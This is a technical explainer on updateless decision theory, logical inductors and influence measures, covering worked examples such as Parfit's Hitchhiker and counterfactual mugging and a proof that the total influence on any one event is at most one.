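# Bounding an agent's influence on the world in updateless decision theory and logical inductors

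## Updateless decisions, logical inductors and the worry about early commitments

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will bring about. In updateless decision theory (UDT), the agent follows the policy that is best according to its prior, meaning the beliefs it had before it observed anything. It uses its observations only to find out which part of the policy applies now. On the usual account, the agent instead revises its beliefs after observing something and takes the action that looks best by the revised beliefs.

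An updateless agent does well in a world that contains good predictors of its behaviour, but a mistaken belief in its prior may keep affecting its decisions for as long as it exists. Influence measures are a mathematical tool for working out how large that risk is. They quantify how much a decision in one situation changes what happens in another. If the total influence is small, an early belief can override later judgement only a limited number of times.

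### Why follow a plan made in advance

In Parfit's Hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a traveller is dying of thirst in a desert. A driver who is very good at reading people will take her to town if and only if he expects her to pay him 10,000 dollars once she is there. After the rescue, she gains nothing by paying. An agent who updates would therefore keep the money, and the driver, predicting this, leaves her in the desert. An updateless agent asks which policy would have been best to have all along. That policy is to pay, because the driver rescues travellers he expects to pay, so she pays when she reaches town.

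A bank that lends only to people who seem likely to repay poses an everyday version of the same problem. The same reasoning can also favour refusing to pay. Suppose a house has a 1 percent chance of termites, which would cost 10,000 dollars to remove. A reliable predictor sends the owner a letter only if exactly one of these is true: the house has termites, or the owner would respond to the letter by sending 100 dollars. Refusing is the better policy, even though an owner who reads the letter may feel that paying would be good news about the termites. Owners whose policy is to pay get the letter 99 percent of the time and lose 199 dollars on average (99 in payments and 100 in expected repairs). Owners whose policy is to refuse get it 1 percent of the time and lose an average of 100 dollars, all in repairs, because termites are equally common in both groups.

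There is also an argument from stability. An agent that can rewrite its own decision procedure and expects to meet predictors will expect to lose by updating in cases like the desert, so it would replace an updating procedure as soon as it could. If we want to know how a capable agent will decide in the long run, we have a reason to study the procedures it would keep.

### Histories, policies and environments

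To describe these cases exactly, we model the world as a sequence of observations, each 0 or 1. A *history* is a finite sequence of observations. In a game with two observations, the agent must act at three histories: the empty history ∅, before any observation, and the histories 0 and 1. The complete histories 00, 01, 10 and 11 end the game, and each has a utility between 0 and 1.

A *policy* π gives the probability of each action at every history where the agent acts. The only actions are again 0 and 1, so one number per history is enough. Let π(h) be the probability of action 1 at history h. A policy on this tree then consists of the three numbers π(∅), π(0) and π(1).

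The desert fits on the tree. Let the first observation be 1 if the driver stops and 0 if he drives on. At history 1 the traveller is in town, and action 1 is to pay. The second observation shows whether the money is gone. Give death a utility of 0, rescue without payment a utility of 1, and rescue with payment 0.99. Suppose the driver reads her so well that he stops with exactly the probability with which she would pay, p = π(1). Her expected utility is then

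p × [0.99p + 1 × (1 − p)] = p − 0.01p²,

which rises all the way from 0 at p = 0 to 0.99 at p = 1. Once she is in town the comparison looks quite different, since keeping the money gives 1 and paying gives 0.99. The updating agent makes this second comparison and the updateless agent makes the one before it.

In an ordinary environment, the chance of the next observation depends on the history so far and on the agent's past actions. Whether the driver stops, however, depends on what the traveller would do at a history that has not happened yet and never will if the driver drives on. A *policy-selection environment* is one in which the next observation after any history may depend on the agent's whole policy. Formally, it is a function e that takes a history h and a policy π and returns the probabilities of the next observation. In the desert, the chance of a 1 after ∅ is π(1). Multiplying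 such chances along a path gives the probability of each complete history under π, and weighting the utilities by these probabilities gives the expected utility of π.

This definition is as general as it could be, but because the environment may treat each policy differently, a full description of the environment needs separate entries for every policy. Counting only policies that never randomise, there are 2³ = 8 on the two-observation tree. With ten observations, the agent acts at 1,023 histories, and the number of such policies is 2 to the power 1,023, which has 308 digits.

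### UDT1.0 and UDT1.1

Updateless decision theory began with a forum post, Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm S. S receives an input X, consisting of all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. The world is a program that calls S. If S returns Y on input X, then every part of the world that runs S on X gets Y, and so does a predictor who works out what S would do. In this version of the theory, called UDT1.0, S considers each possible output for X, estimates how the world program would run if S returned it, and picks the one with the highest overall expected utility as judged from the prior.

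The procedure keeps the possibilities that the input has ruled out. In counterfactual mugging, one of Dai's examples, this leads the agent to give up money after a coin toss because of what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way.

An updateless agent can still learn. In Dai's example, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and an algorithm must state the probability of red before each draw. It is scored logarithmically, a standard way of rewarding accurate probabilities. Its answer after seeing one red ball affects the score only in runs that begin with a red ball. To get the best average score over all possible orders of drawing, it should therefore answer 4/9, as an agent that updates would. The two kinds of agent thus agree when a decision affects only what comes after it, and differ when something else also depends on that decision.

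In February 2010 Dai posted a revision, *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*. He had assumed that choosing the best output for each input would produce the best overall policy, but had since found an apparent counterexample. Under the revised theory, UDT1.1, the agent chooses the whole policy at the start and then looks up what it prescribes.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the two versions side by side, and the difference turns out to be small on paper. Let E stand for a way the world might run and U(E) for its utility. UDT1.0 waits for the input X and then maximises, over outputs Y,

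EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E),

where the sum runs over all E, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability the agent assigns to E if it returns Y on X. UDT1.1 maximises, over complete input-output mappings f,

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

before it has looked at any input. It stores the winner f* and returns f*(X) whenever X comes.

On the two-observation tree, UDT1.0 compares two actions each time it has to act, while UDT1.1 compares eight policies once. Both versions pay in the desert problem. UDT1.0 can go wrong when the best action at one history depends on what the agent does at another, because it chooses each action taking the others as given and may fail to coordinate with itself. UDT1.1 avoids this problem, but it must search every policy, which no computer will ever be able to do when the number of policies has 308 digits.

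Dai's algorithm gets its probabilities from a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which he left as a placeholder. McAllister's M is the same placeholder. Everything an updateless agent does depends on how this subroutine is specified, above all on what the agent believes about how its policy affects the world.

### The worry about lock-in

An agent that chooses its policy at the start makes every decision before it has seen anything and after hardly any time to think. Its later selves all know more, but they cannot change the policy.

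This would be harmless for an idealised agent. A policy covers every history, so the first self can include the best response to any possible evidence, even an instruction to study a question for a year and then do whatever seems best. This becomes a problem when the first self has ordinary limits, because it can't compare all the policies or foresee every eventuality, and it makes mistakes about mathematics as well as about the world.

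A good enough prior might solve this problem for UDT1.1, but it would have to specify which predictors exist, how accurate they are, what they reward, and which commitments are worth making. An agent that learns gets this kind of information from observation. UDT1.1 assumes that the prior contains it before the first observation, and doesn't explain how it got there.

A poor prior would also matter less if experience corrected it. Experience often corrects beliefs about the ordinary consequences of actions, but beliefs about what would have happened under another policy are much harder to correct.

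An agent might start out convinced that a fairly accurate predictor fixed the first observation by checking whether the agent's policy is to play action 0 at every history, for ever. Much later, everything the agent has learned favours playing action 1, but it is hard to see what it could observe that would count against the old conviction. A good first observation fits the conviction, since the agent's policy was to obey. A bad one fits too, since the predictor is only fairly accurate and the agent can still believe that obeying made a good one more likely. The agent can't test the conviction by playing 1 now, because that doesn't replay the first observation. An updateless agent with this conviction won't want to experiment anyway, because it thinks that being the sort of agent who experiments makes a bad first observation more likely.

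If anything, the old conviction's influence grows as the agent makes more observations. Suppose each observation is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so that a particular history of ten observations has a prior probability of 1 in 1,024. Utility runs from 0 to 1, so acting well at that history can add less than 0.001 to expected utility under the prior. Now suppose the agent believes that playing 1 there would lower the chance of a good first observation by one percentage point, and that a good first observation makes the difference between utility 0 and utility 1. By its own estimate, playing 1 would lower expected utility by 0.01, about ten times the largest possible gain, so the agent does not play 1. After twenty observations, the present history has a prior probability of about one in a million. If the believed effect on the first observation is still one percentage point, the expected loss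 is about ten thousand times the largest possible gain at the present history. An updating agent never gets into this position, because it assigns probability 1 to the history it is in.

A *deferral* is a decision made to serve an earlier self's interests or beliefs rather than the situation at hand. *Lock-in* is permanent control of later decisions by a poor early plan or belief. The traveller who pays the driver is deferring, and she is right to. Going back to updating would prevent lock-in, but it would also eliminate deferral, and the traveller would no longer be rescued. Ideally, an agent would keep the profitable deferrals and, over time, stop making the foolish ones.

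No agent can manage this in every policy-selection environment. For any policy, there is an environment that gives a good outcome to that policy alone and a terrible one to all others, so no way of choosing does well in every environment. An agent who gives enough weight to one of these environments has a strong reason to follow the policy it rewards at every history. Learning theory, which studies what a learner can guarantee, has a similar result. Learning a completely arbitrary yes-or-no property of 20-bit strings takes roughly as many examples as there are strings, about a million, because the examples already seen give no information about the next one. Learners succeed when the possibilities have some structure to exploit. A guarantee against lock-in, if there is one, will therefore hold only for some restricted class of environments.

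The arithmetic above also suggests that the restriction would have to limit the total influence an environment allows on any one event. In that arithmetic, the agent could believe in a one-point influence on the first observation at every history, however many there were. If the total is limited, most histories must have very little influence, and the agent can then make most decisions to suit its current situation.

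### Logical inductors

The first self and all its successors are also ignorant of some mathematical facts. A predictor's conclusion about an agent and the agent's own action at some distant history are both facts about computations. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help with this uncertainty. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then that claim follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability then require anyone to be at least as confident of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, which is impossible for someone who hasn't computed the digit.

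*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a standard that a reasoner with limited computing time can meet, and describes it as a market. Each sentence of a formal language has a share worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the market sets a price for each share, which serves as the sentence's probability, so a price of 75 cents means that the reasoner gives the sentence a 75 percent chance of being true. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process establishes more and more sentences as true, like a community of mathematicians adding checked proofs to a database.

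Traders bet against these prices. A *trader* is a computable strategy that takes the day and the price history so far and outputs buy and sell orders. In the worked example, "1 + 1 = 2" is priced at 90 cents, "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents and Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents. A trader that treats the first price as too low and the other two as too high buys four shares of the first sentence, sells three of the second and sells one of the third, for a net outlay of 2.47 dollars. The market maker must accept every order at the posted price.

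The traders face two restrictions. A trader's strategy for day n must be computable in time polynomial in n, the usual mathematical standard for "efficient", and the size of each order must vary continuously with the prices. The second restriction is needed because of sentences such as "this sentence is true if and only if its price is below 50 cents". If traders could buy at every price below 50 cents and sell at every price from 50 cents up, no price would balance the market. With continuous strategies, there is always a price in between at which the trader neither buys nor sells. This matters for an agent whose actions depend on its own probabilities, because its beliefs about what it will do can have this form.

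A trader *exploits* the market if its possible gains have no upper limit but its possible losses do. Its gains and losses on a given day are calculated by valuing its holdings in every way still consistent with what the deductive process has established. Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the proof arrives, the trader could lose everything it has spent. After that, each share is certainly worth a dollar, so the trader makes 50 cents a day. Its possible losses are limited to what it spent before the proof, while its profit grows without limit, so it exploits the market. A *logical inductor* is a market that no efficient trader exploits. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable one exists for any deductive process.

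Suppose a program can quickly list a sequence of theorems that take longer and longer to prove. If the price of the nth theorem on day n were repeatedly and noticeably below a dollar, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, collect the difference and start again, risking no more than about a dollar at a time. Since the requirement rules out a trader who can do this endlessly, the prices must approach a dollar long before the proofs are found. Similarly, an inductor comes to assign a probability of about 10 percent to the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7, provided the digits are hard to predict.

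But the criterion rules out only unlimited gains, so a logical inductor can lose any finite amount to a trader. Suppose a market keeps "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents through day 999, long after the proof, and prices it at exactly one dollar from day 1,000 onwards. A trader who bought a share every day has made just under 500 dollars and will make nothing more this way. The market still satisfies the criterion with respect to that trader, and would do so even if the correction had come later and the trader had made 50 million dollars. In fact, changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues state that the good properties hold in the limit or with poor bounds on how soon they arrive, and that the algorithm is far too inefficient to use.

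A share in a sentence that no proof ever settles never pays out directly, but traders can still profit from inconsistencies among such sentences. If the market sells ten shares of one sentence for 20 cents each and ten of another for 30 cents each, and it is provable that at least one of the two is true, then the twenty shares cost 5 dollars and are worth at least 10. In the limit, the price of an unsettled sentence also stays strictly between 0 and 1, but within that range it is much less constrained.

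That matters for an updateless agent that takes its probabilities from a logical inductor, because the beliefs that lead to lock-in are about what would have happened under another policy. The agent cannot observe this directly, and an inductor can be wrong about its own influence while losing very little money.

### Where influence measures come from

The proposal to handle lock-in by measuring influence comes from *UDT1.01*, a sequence of posts by the pseudonymous forum author Diffractor (2024), dated 31 March 2024. *UDT1.01* aims to fit updateless decision theory to agents with limited computing power, using the tree of histories and the policy-selection environments described above. It stays close to UDT1.0, which needs no search through all policies, and looks for a class of environments in which choosing one action at a time works tolerably well.

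Diffractor numbered the posts out of ten, and five had appeared by late 2025: a survey of earlier work on the theory, an introduction to influence measures, a post on which observations an agent can plan for, a post of miscellaneous results, and a post on logical inductors. According to the description of *UDT1.01*, the eighth post will give an algorithm, but that post had not appeared by then. The published posts therefore contain definitions and arguments about influence measures, but not the finished decision procedure that Diffractor meant to build on them.

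## How influence is defined and measured

An agent that chooses one action at a time, as UDT1.0 does, needs to know what difference that action makes. In a general policy-selection environment, this may be undefined until the agent's actions at other histories are fixed. Suppose a predictor gives a prize if the agent would play the same action at two particular histories. Switching from 0 to 1 at one of them wins the prize if the agent would play 1 at the other, and loses it if the agent would play 0 there. On a tree with 1,023 histories, the effect of one action could depend on the actions at all 1,022 others.

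The difficulty disappears when the contributions of different decisions add up. To maximise f₁(x) + f₂(y) + f₃(z), one can choose the best x, y and z separately, because each term depends on only one variable. If the value of a policy on the ten-observation tree were a sum of this kind, with one term per history, the agent could find its best policy with 1,023 comparisons, each between two actions.

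The same structure appears in what Diffractor calls linear games, where each player's payoff is a weighted sum of terms, one for each player's action. Bob's move therefore changes Ann's payoff by the same amount whatever Carol does. An updateless agent resembles a team of players, one at each history, who all share the same goal. The aim is to find environments in which each of these players has a separate effect on what happens.

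### Locally affine environments

A function is *affine* if it is a constant plus a weighted sum of its inputs. In a *locally affine environment*, the chance of each next observation after any history is an affine function of the policy's action probabilities. Raising π(h) by 0.1 therefore changes that chance by the same amount regardless of π(h)'s starting value or what the agent would do at other histories.

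Whether an environment has this property depends on how its predictors work. Take a predictor who can simulate the agent at histories 0 and 1 and who gives a reward for action 1:

| How the predictor decides | Chance of the reward | Affine? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulates the agent once, at history 0 | π(0) | Yes |
| Tosses a coin to pick one of the two histories, then simulates the agent once there | ½π(0) + ½π(1) | Yes |
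| Simulates the agent at both histories and requires action 1 both times | π(0) · π(1) | No |
| Works out π(0) exactly and requires at least 0.99 | 0 below 0.99, otherwise 1 | No |

In the third case, the effect of a change at history 0 is proportional to π(1), so it is zero if the agent would never play 1 at the other history. In the fourth, only history 0 matters, and changing π(0) usually has no effect, except that a tiny change near 0.99 can produce the entire effect.

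Other work on such problems also treats parts of the world as functions of the agent's policy. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) calls these parts *dependants*. If the agent's policy is π₀, dependant j follows the policy F_j(π₀), where F_j is a "dependence function". An exact copy of the agent has the affine dependence function F_j(π₀) = π₀, while a dependant who reacts only above some threshold has a discontinuous one. Dependence can also arise without simulation, as when human drivers anticipate an autonomous car's driving style, an example from *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026).

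The definition of a locally affine environment allows outputs below 0 or above 1. For example, let the chance of a 1 after the empty history be 0.5 + 0.4π(0) + 0.4π(1). For an agent that plays 1 at both histories, this gives 1.3 for a 1 and −0.3 for a 0, which sum to 1 but are not probabilities. A *strong locally affine environment* is one whose outputs lie between 0 and 1 for every policy. This condition also limits the total influence on any one event. The weaker notion is still useful because approximations to more complicated environments often have outputs outside this range.

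Both definitions apply to a single step through the tree. The probability of a complete history is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so neither it nor expected utility is necessarily affine in the policy.

### Signed weights and influence measures

With two actions and two observations, the chance of observation 1 after history b in a locally affine environment is

c_b + Σ s_b(h) · π(h),

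where the sum runs over all histories h at which the agent acts. The constant c_b is the chance of a 1 if the agent would play 0 everywhere. The weight s_b(h) is the amount by which that chance rises when the agent switches from 0 to 1 at h. If the weight is negative, playing 1 at h makes a 0 after b more likely instead. If it is zero, the action at h makes no difference to what follows b.

Suppose the chance of a 1 after ∅ is 0.4 + 0.2π(∅) − 0.1π(0) + 0.3π(1). An agent that plays 0 everywhere has a 0.4 chance of seeing a 1 first. Playing 1 only at history 1 raises this to 0.7, playing 1 only at history 0 lowers it to 0.3, and playing 1 everywhere makes it 0.8.

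The same comparisons recover the weights when only the environment's outputs are available. The policy that always plays 0 gives the constant c_b. The policy that plays 1 at h and 0 everywhere else gives c_b + s_b(h), and subtracting c_b leaves s_b(h). For each b, this takes 4 policies on the two-observation tree and 1,024 on the ten-observation tree. These policies determine the chance of a 1 after b for every other policy, including those that randomise.

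The weights s_b make up the *signed influence measure of b*. Mathematicians use the term "signed measure" for something like a probability distribution whose entries may be negative and need not add up to 1. The *influence measure of b* keeps the sizes of the weights and drops their signs:

m_b(h) = |s_b(h)|.

If m_b(h) = 0.03, switching the action at h changes the chance of what comes after b by 3 percentage points, for example from 50 percent to 53 or 47 percent. The effect is proportional to the change in π(h), so moving π(h) from 0.2 to 0.7 changes the chance by 1.5 points.

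An agent needs the signs of the weights to decide what to do, but signed weights can cancel when they are added to measure how much its decisions matter. Weights of 0.5 and −0.5 at two histories add up to zero, even though each decision can change the probability by 0.5. The signs also depend on an arbitrary choice of labels. Swapping the names of the two actions at h reverses the sign of s_b(h) and changes the constant, but does not change m_b(h).

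One weight per pair of histories is enough only because there are two actions. With three or more, the size of the effect depends on which action replaces which. Influence measures also exist for the general case, but their definition is more complicated.

The kind of influence m_b(h) describes depends on where h lies relative to b. If h is b itself or an earlier part of it, the influence is ordinary causal influence, in which an action affects a later observation. If h continues b, the influence is retroactive, because the event depended on what the agent would do at h, even though the agent acts there only after the event. If h and b lie on separate branches, no single run of the world passes through both, and Diffractor calls an effect between them acausal.

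A decision can have more than one kind of influence. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, the traveller's decision at history 1 about whether to pay has a retroactive influence of m_∅(1) = 1 on whether the driver stopped for her. It also has an ordinary influence of m_1(1) = 1 on whether her money is gone afterwards.

An influence measure only describes how events depend on an agent's policy, whereas a penalty on side effects is meant to discourage an AI system from changing its surroundings. The term also has a different meaning in statistics, where the influence of a data point is how much an estimate would change without that point.

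### Influence across branches in counterfactual mugging

In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), an honest and perfectly reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for 100 dollars. On heads, Omega gives the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The agent learns of the arrangement after the coin has landed tails. Nesov adds that the offer won't be repeated and that, even if there are many worlds, the coin lands the same way in practically all of them. Paying therefore can't be an investment in a later round or a way to help a version of the agent in a world where the coin landed heads.

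The problem fits on the two-observation tree. Let the first observation be 0 for tails and 1 for heads, and let action 1 at history 0 be to pay. The chances of observing a 1 are then as follows:

| History b | Meaning of a 1 after b | Chance of a 1 | Influence of the choice to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | The coin lands heads | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 (tails) | The agent's 100 dollars are gone | π(0) | 1 |
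| 1 (heads) | The 10,000 dollars arrive | π(0) | 1 |

The last row contains the influence that makes the problem strange. The agent decides whether to pay at history 0, and this decision completely determines what happens after history 1, although the two histories never occur together. The agent's expected gain in dollars, judged before the toss, is

0.5 × 10,000 × π(0) − 0.5 × 100 × π(0) = 4,950 × π(0).

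Being willing to pay therefore gains 5,000 dollars in prior expectation and costs 50. An agent that updates can accept every number in the table and still refuse to pay, because after seeing tails it gives history 1 a probability of zero and counts only the loss of 100 dollars. Updateless and updating agents thus disagree about whether to count an effect on a branch that didn't happen.

Because the stakes are so unequal, even a very small influence can determine the agent's decision. Suppose Omega predicts correctly only 90 percent of the time, whichever policy the agent has. The chance of the reward after heads is then 0.1 + 0.8π(0), so the influence drops from 1 to 0.8. The expected gain from being willing to pay drops from 5,000 dollars to 4,000, still far more than the expected cost of 50 dollars. The gain equals the cost only when the influence is down to 0.01, which corresponds to a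 predictor that is right 50.5 percent of the time.

A comment beneath Nesov's post introduces a second predictor, No-mega, who gives 10,000 dollars to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. The agent makes no choice when it meets No-mega. Its choice in the Omega problem still has an influence of size 1 on whether No-mega rewards it, but now the signed weight is −1. If the agent meets No-mega with prior probability q and Omega otherwise, being willing to pay is worth

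4,950 × (1 − q) − 10,000 × q

dollars in expectation, which is positive only if q is below about 33 percent.

An updating agent can ignore No-mega once Omega has appeared, but an updateless agent still weighs the two predictors by their probability before either appeared. It should pay only if, beforehand, No-mega was less than about half as likely as Omega. The influence measures quantify how strongly each reward depends on the decision, not how likely each predictor is.

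### How many numbers an environment needs

Local affineness also makes an environment much shorter to describe. A general policy-selection environment needs an entry for every combination of a history, a policy and a next observation. Write |A| for the number of actions, |O| for the number of observations and n for the number of steps. The agent acts at roughly |O|ⁿ histories, so it has roughly |A|^(|O|ⁿ) policies that don't randomise. Diffractor accordingly estimates that a general environment takes about

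|A|^(|O|ⁿ) · |O|^(n+1)

numbers to specify. A locally affine environment needs only a weight for each pair of histories, each action and each next observation, or about

|A| · |O|^(2n+1)

numbers. With two actions and two observations, the estimates grow like this:

| Number of steps n | General environment | Locally affine environment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,096 | 256 |
| 5 | about 275 billion | 4,096 |
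| 10 | a number with 312 digits | about 4.2 million |

These estimates are too high. With three steps, the agent acts at 7 histories, not 8, and the chance of a 0 follows from the chance of a 1. An exact count gives 7 × 128 = 896 numbers for the general environment and 7 × 8 = 56 for the locally affine one (seven weights and a constant for each history).

Describing the effect of each decision instead of each policy greatly reduces the number of values to learn. A learner might be able to estimate a few million weights, but it could not fill in a table whose number of entries has 312 digits. The number of weights still grows exponentially with the length of the history, however. Fifty steps would require about 5 × 10³⁰ of them, so an agent with a long life would have to group similar histories or find some other way to avoid listing them all.

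### Linearising at a default policy

Many environments that are not locally affine can be approximated by ones that are. The method is the one used in calculus to replace a curve with its tangent. Choose a *default policy* π₀, such as the agent's best guess about how it will behave, and find how fast the chance of a 1 after b changes as π(h) moves away from π₀(h) with everything else held still. That rate of change becomes the weight s_b(h). If e₁(b, π) is the true chance of a 1 after b, then for policies close to the default

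e₁(b, π) ≈ e₁(b, π₀) + Σ s_b(h) · (π(h) − π₀(h)).

The right-hand side is affine in π, so doing this for every b produces a locally affine environment.

Consider again the predictor who simulates the agent at histories 0 and 1 and requires action 1 both times, so that the chance of the reward is π(0) · π(1). The rate of change with respect to π(0) is π(1), which has no fixed value until the default policy supplies one. If the default is to play 1 with probability 0.5 at each history, both weights are 0.5 and the approximation is

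0.25 + 0.5 × (π(0) − 0.5) + 0.5 × (π(1) − 0.5).

When both probabilities rise to 0.6, the approximation gives 0.35, and the true chance is 0.36. When both rise to 1, it gives 0.75 although the reward is certain, and when both fall to 0, it gives −0.25.

The choice of default can hide an influence altogether. If the agent's default is to play 0 at both histories, both weights are zero, because changing one action achieves nothing while the other stays at 0. An agent that relied on these weights would see no reason to change either action, even though changing both would guarantee the reward. A similar problem arises with the predictor who requires π(0) to be at least 0.99, because the rate of change is zero away from the threshold and undefined at the threshold, where there is a jump.

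Linearising can also make an influence look enormous. In the termite problem, the letter comes only if the house has termites or the owner would pay, but not both. Assume that the predictor never errs, and let p be the probability that the owner would pay. The first observation is whether the letter arrives, and the second is whether an inspection then finds termites. The letter arrives with probability

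0.01 × (1 − p) + 0.99 × p = 0.01 + 0.98p,

so the decision to pay has an influence of 0.98 on the letter, and this step is affine without any approximation. But among owners who get the letter, the chance of termites is

0.01 × (1 − p) / (0.01 + 0.98p),

which is far from a straight line. It is 1 for an owner who would never pay, has already fallen to 0.01 for one who would pay half the time, and reaches 0 for one who always would.

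The influence of paying on whether the inspection finds termites after a letter is about 0.04 if the default is to pay half the time, but 99 if the default is never to pay. In the second case, the approximate chance of termites is 1 − 99p, where p is the probability of paying, and this becomes negative once p exceeds about 1 percent. A strong locally affine environment cannot contain a weight that large, because switching a single action would push the output far outside the range from 0 to 1.

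The owner still has no power over the termites. Changing p only alters how often they turn up in houses that received a letter and in houses that didn't. The event with a weight of 99 comes after a letter, and an owner who never pays has only a 1 percent chance of receiving one. A large influence on what follows a history therefore need not mean a large effect on expected utility.

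## Why the total influence on one event can be at most one

Many smaller weights can together push a probability outside the range from 0 to 1, just as a single weight of 99 would, so their sum must be limited too. For any history b, the influences m_b(h) of all the agent's decisions on what follows b add up to at most 1.

Diffractor's intuition for this bound is that if decisions everywhere strongly affected whether something is observed, some policy would push the probability of observing it above 1 or below 0. A full proof for the case of two actions and two observations takes a few lines.

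### The proof with two observations

The chance of a 1 after b is c_b + Σ s_b(h) · π(h). To make this chance as high as possible, the agent plays 1 wherever the weight is positive and 0 everywhere else. To make it as low as possible, the agent plays 1 only where the weight is negative. The two results are

highest = c_b + (sum of the positive weights)

lowest = c_b + (sum of the negative weights).

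Subtracting the second from the first removes the constant and turns every negative weight into a positive one, so

highest − lowest = Σ |s_b(h)| = Σ m_b(h).

In a strong locally affine environment, the output is a probability for every policy, including these two. Two numbers between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1, so Σ m_b(h) ≤ 1.

For the earlier example 0.4 + 0.2π(∅) − 0.1π(0) + 0.3π(1), the highest value is 0.9 and the lowest is 0.3. The difference of 0.6 is the sum of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3.

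It follows that at most 100 histories can have an influence of 0.01 or more on the same event, however long the agent lives. If the tree never ends, the argument still works for any finite set of histories, with the agent playing 0 outside the set, so an infinite sum of influences cannot exceed 1 either. The earlier arithmetic about lock-in relied on the belief that the agent's decision at every history has an influence of 0.01 on the first observation. The bound rules out this belief, because with ten observations the total would be 1,023 × 0.01 = 10.23.

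The converse fails, since the earlier function 0.5 + 0.4π(0) + 0.4π(1) has a total influence of only 0.8 but reaches 1.3. Lowering the constant to 0.1 would keep its values between 0 and 1.

The bound also applies to each event separately, so it doesn't limit how many events one decision can influence. In counterfactual mugging, the choice to pay has an influence of 1 on two different events. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, the traveller's decision about paying has an influence of 1 on whether the driver stops, so nothing else she might do can affect it.

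### More observations and more actions

With three or more possible observations, switching an action moves probability from some of them to others. The natural measure of this effect is the total variation distance between the old and new probabilities. This is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, which equals half the sum of the absolute changes. With two observations, it equals |s_b(h)|.

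In the following example, the possible observations are red, amber and green, and the agent's action at history "green" has no influence.

| | Red | Amber | Green | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance if the agent always plays 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | |
| Change from playing 1 at ∅ | +0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Change from playing 1 at "red" | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Change from playing 1 at "amber" | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 | 0.2 |
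| Sum of the losses | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Suppose a policy plays 1 exactly where doing so lowers the chance of red. Red's chance then falls by the sum of all its losses, with no gains to offset them. Since the chance can't fall below 0, these losses add up to at most red's starting chance of 0.5. By the same argument, amber can lose at most 0.3 and green at most 0.2, though the worst policy is different for each color. All the losses together are therefore at most 1, the sum of the starting chances. Each switch takes away exactly as much probability as it moves, so the total influence equals the sum of the losses and is at most 1 for any number of observations.

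Applying the two-observation argument to each colour separately would give a weaker bound. It would limit the absolute changes to 1 per colour, or 3 altogether, so the total influence could be as high as 1.5.

The limit is the same when the agent has more than two actions. At each history, we can pick the two actions for which switching from one to the other changes the event's probability the most, and consider only policies that choose between those two. The argument above then applies unchanged.

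### An environment that demands perfect obedience

The standard example of a trap for an updateless agent is an environment that rewards one exact policy and punishes any deviation from it. On a tree with three observations, the agent acts at 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 histories. Call the prescribed action at each history 0. A predictor simulates the agent once at each history and sets the first observation to 1, the good outcome, only if the agent takes action 0 in all seven simulations. The probability that the first observation is 1 is then the product of the seven probabilities of taking action 0, 1 − π(h).

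This is not an affine function. Linearised at the obedient policy, it becomes

1 − Σ π(h),

because an agent that obeys everywhere else loses the good start entirely by deviating at any one history. Each of the seven decisions therefore has an influence of 1 on the first observation, and the total is 7. The approximation is exact for an agent that deviates at no history or at one. For an agent that deviates everywhere, it gives a "probability" of 1 − 7 = −6.

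The true chance in that case is 0, so the trap itself is coherent. Once the first deviation has ruined the start, a second changes nothing. In an affine environment, however, every later deviation must do as much damage as the first. Such an environment cannot give every decision the power to ruin everything, because the probability can fall by at most 1 in total.

A milder predictor might pick one of the seven histories at random and check only what the agent would do there. The chance of a good start is then 1 − (1/7) Σ π(h), which lies between 0 and 1 for every policy. Each decision has an influence of 1/7, so the total is exactly 1. With ten observations, the same predictor would give each decision an influence of 1/1,023.

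The trap's total of 7 also depends on the default policy. The trap is dangerous for an agent that already expects to obey. An agent that expects to toss a fair coin at every history will probably disobey somewhere anyway, so each weight shrinks to 1/64 in size and the total to about 0.11.

### Why evidence doesn't free the agent

Even an agent that updates can get stuck in a similar way. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) studied AIXI, an idealised agent that gives some prior probability to every computable environment, updates on its observations and maximises expected reward. They constructed a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow an arbitrary computable policy.

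The construction starts from an ordinary prior mixture of environments, ξ, and adds an environment ν. As long as the agent follows the chosen policy, ν produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as ξ. Once the agent deviates, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. The new prior weights ν and ξ in the ratio 1 to ε, where ε is a small number.

While the agent obeys, every observation is exactly as likely under ν as under ξ, so the ratio of their weights never changes and ν keeps a posterior probability of 1/(1 + ε). Rewards are scaled so that the best possible future has value 1. A deviation earns nothing if ν is true, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε). This is less than ε, so the agent obeys whenever it expects more than ε from obeying. With ε = 0.01, it stays about 99 percent sure of ν and deviates only if it expects almost no reward from the prescribed policy. *Embedded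 Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the dogmatic prior as a notable example of a bad prior that can keep AIXI from ever converging to optimal behaviour.

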